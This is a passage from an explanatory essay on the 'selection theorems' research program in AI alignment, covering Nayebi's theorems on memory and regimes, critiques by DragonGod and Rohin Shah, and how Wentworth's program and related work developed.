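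In Nayebi's result about regimes, what an agent has to remember depends on its tasks. A regime is a hidden condition that changes which answer is right. For instance, a shop door might open on 75 percent of pushes on weekdays and 25 percent at weekends, while looking the same on both. If a robot has to bet on whether the door will open on both kinds of day, and its average regret is 1 percent, its memory can confuse weekdays with weekends in at most 3 percent of the relevant cases. If the robot works only on weekdays, the theorem doesn't require it to keep track of the day. Nayebi compares memory variables that track regimes to functional building blocks of emotion, because they persist and influence behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything.

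Badly balanced tasks select for very little. Suppose "yes" is the better bet on 98 percent of the tests and "no" on the other 2 percent, and the better bet always has a 75 percent chance of winning. A machine that always bets "yes" then has an average regret of only 1.3 percent. Nayebi therefore has to assume that tests clearly favoring "yes" and tests clearly favoring "no" both come up reasonably often.

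So the first half of the argument is sound, but the conclusion follows only for someone who selects with a purpose. Nobody chose the tasks that shaped *E. coli*, and a biologist can study what those tasks selected for without any view about how bacteria should think.

Even a developer with a purpose often only needs to recognize good *results*. Knowing who won is enough to train a chess program. Developers can score a maze robot by whether it got out, and an agent choosing between the two bills by how much money it took. If the agent then takes the $10 every time, its developers have gotten good choices without a theory of how to make them.

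One could also try to avoid the choice by including every possible task. Richens and colleagues' theorem, for example, covers all goals up to a certain length. But an agent much smaller than its world can't be good at everything, so training has to trade some tasks against others, and somebody has to decide how much each task counts. That decision is again about which results matter, and it doesn't require a theory of reasoning.

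The argument does hold where people disagree about what a good result is. Whoever trains an agent on Newcomb's problem has to decide whether to compare actions or whole policies, which is very close to the dispute between causal decision theory and its rivals. In counterfactual mugging, they have to decide which rounds count towards the score. An overseer who grades choices in advance has to rely on some decision theory. In these cases, choosing a training setup means taking a side in the normative question, even if the person choosing doesn't notice.

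A good result can also come from bad reasoning, as when a robot gets out of a maze by looking for green doors. The score doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad, so a developer who cares about the difference needs to know something about the reasoning they want.

Nayebi instead emphasizes the prediction that similar structures will emerge across different kinds of AI systems, and calls them "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". But the theorem about matching memories compares two agents on the *same* tests, so it gives no reason to expect the same structure in two systems whose developers chose very different tasks.

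### Is "agent" the right category?

DragonGod, who reviewed the program post as "an aspiring selection theorist", considers selection theorems the most promising research of this theoretical kind. He compares them with results about the speed of algorithms. To sort ten items by comparing two at a time, a program has to distinguish 3,628,800 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 orders, and in the worst case the program needs at least 22. This limit holds on every computer and for every method of choosing the comparisons. DragonGod hopes selection theorems will similarly hold for AI systems whatever training methods come next.

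In the review, DragonGod objects to the word "agent" as a poor fit for pretrained language models. One can describe even a calculator as an agent, but this doesn't help predict what it will do. DragonGod would rather study artifacts, meaning any products of optimization. They include brains, trained networks, sorting algorithms and even the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces as an approximation to the square root of 2. Constructor theorems would derive what the products of a given objective have in common, while artifact theorems would work out which objective produced a given artifact.

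In the AXRP interview, Wentworth partly answers a similar question. He uses "agency" to name a group of ideas, including intelligence, optimization and world models, that he expects researchers will have to work out together, much as Newton had to with force, mass and acceleration. On this view, researchers can start with agents without committing to the usual picture of them.

Some existing theorems also apply to systems that aren't agents. For example, a predictor that never chooses its own actions could take Nayebi's betting tests with hidden states, and the conclusions about memory would apply to it.

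The wider category has a drawback. DragonGod proposes treating two optimization processes as identical if they have the same objective, space of possible designs and optimizing power. But the same objective can produce very different networks, as in the example of the lamp and two dials. A constructor theorem could prove only that the two weights add up to 2, which isn't enough to predict what the network does when somebody turns only one dial.

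Artifact theorems have the opposite problem, because many objectives can lead to the same product. A robot that follows the left wall might have been selected for leaving mazes or for staying close to walls, and examining the robot wouldn't reveal which.

Rohin Shah has a different concern about scope. He is more excited about studying particular ways people might develop advanced AI than about studying abstract models of agents. He doesn't expect a theorem to show that catastrophe follows from intelligence alone. The lamp example supports him, since the result depended on details such as the starting weights. DragonGod could reply that research on one way of building AI becomes much less useful when developers change their methods.

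Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable policies suggests that an intermediate position is possible. It applies to a family of learning algorithms and environments, but its assumptions are about how those algorithms estimate rewards and explore. Shah himself wouldn't discourage people from working on selection theorems, and thought they would be more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed.

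### What has come of the program

Early opinions of the program were mostly favourable. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, called it one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine learning systems. She particularly liked that it gives a rigorous way to think about inductive biases towards agency, meaning the tendency of training to produce agents when other solutions would also fit the data. Kwa also found the post valuable, but he noted the lack of follow-up research and saw no good applications of related work on inductive bias. He wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

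The record on the forum LessWrong fits his impression. Its page on selection theorems lists 20 posts, of which 13 date from 2021 and 2022, one from 2023 and six from later years. Four of those six explain theorems that came from outside the forum. Two cover the causal-model theorem of Richens and Everitt, and two cover an older result from control theory.

In 2022 Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that "selection theorems" was a bad name and that he saw the program as a stopgap, useful because many people could contribute to it quickly. As an early success, he mentioned a team he was mentoring on modularity, which would propose a definition or an explanation, test it on a neural network, watch it fail and try again. He didn't expect selection theorems to be what eventually made the field mature, and had more hope for his work on natural abstractions, the high-level concepts that many different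 agents might share.

His later work followed that preference. According to *The Plan*, his 2025 research update, he spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, part of the mathematics of natural abstractions. He planned to stay with foundational questions until very late in AI's development, even if AI systems do some of the research, because people would still need to understand enough to tell real progress from worthless output. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on that topic full time.

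Since Kwa's comment, theorems of the kind Wentworth wanted have appeared in mainstream machine learning. Nayebi presented one set at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, in a paper that has "selection theorems" in its title and cites Wentworth's program. The program clearly influenced how Nayebi framed the question. Its connection to Richens and colleagues is weaker. They cite and share Wentworth's criticism of the Good Regulator theorem, but their work continues an earlier line of research on causal models. The theorem about ratifiable policies also came about separately from Wentworth's program.

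Most of the recent results are therefore hard to credit to the program, but they do answer Kwa's worry that such theorems might be too hard to prove. His point about applications still stands, because researchers have tested the world-model theorems mainly on small artificial environments, and nobody has yet used one to establish a safety property of a deployed system.

The people behind the two programs have also moved closer together. Wentworth said in 2022 that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had started from very different places but were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. Shallow Review now lists a post by Demski beside Wentworth's work on natural abstractions.

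Demski is still working on the normative question, however. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes his recent work as trying to clarify when people can *justifiably* trust AI. A theorem about what training tends to produce could be evidence that a system deserves trust, but Demski would still need to determine how much evidence is enough and how someone should weigh it when the system is more capable than they are.
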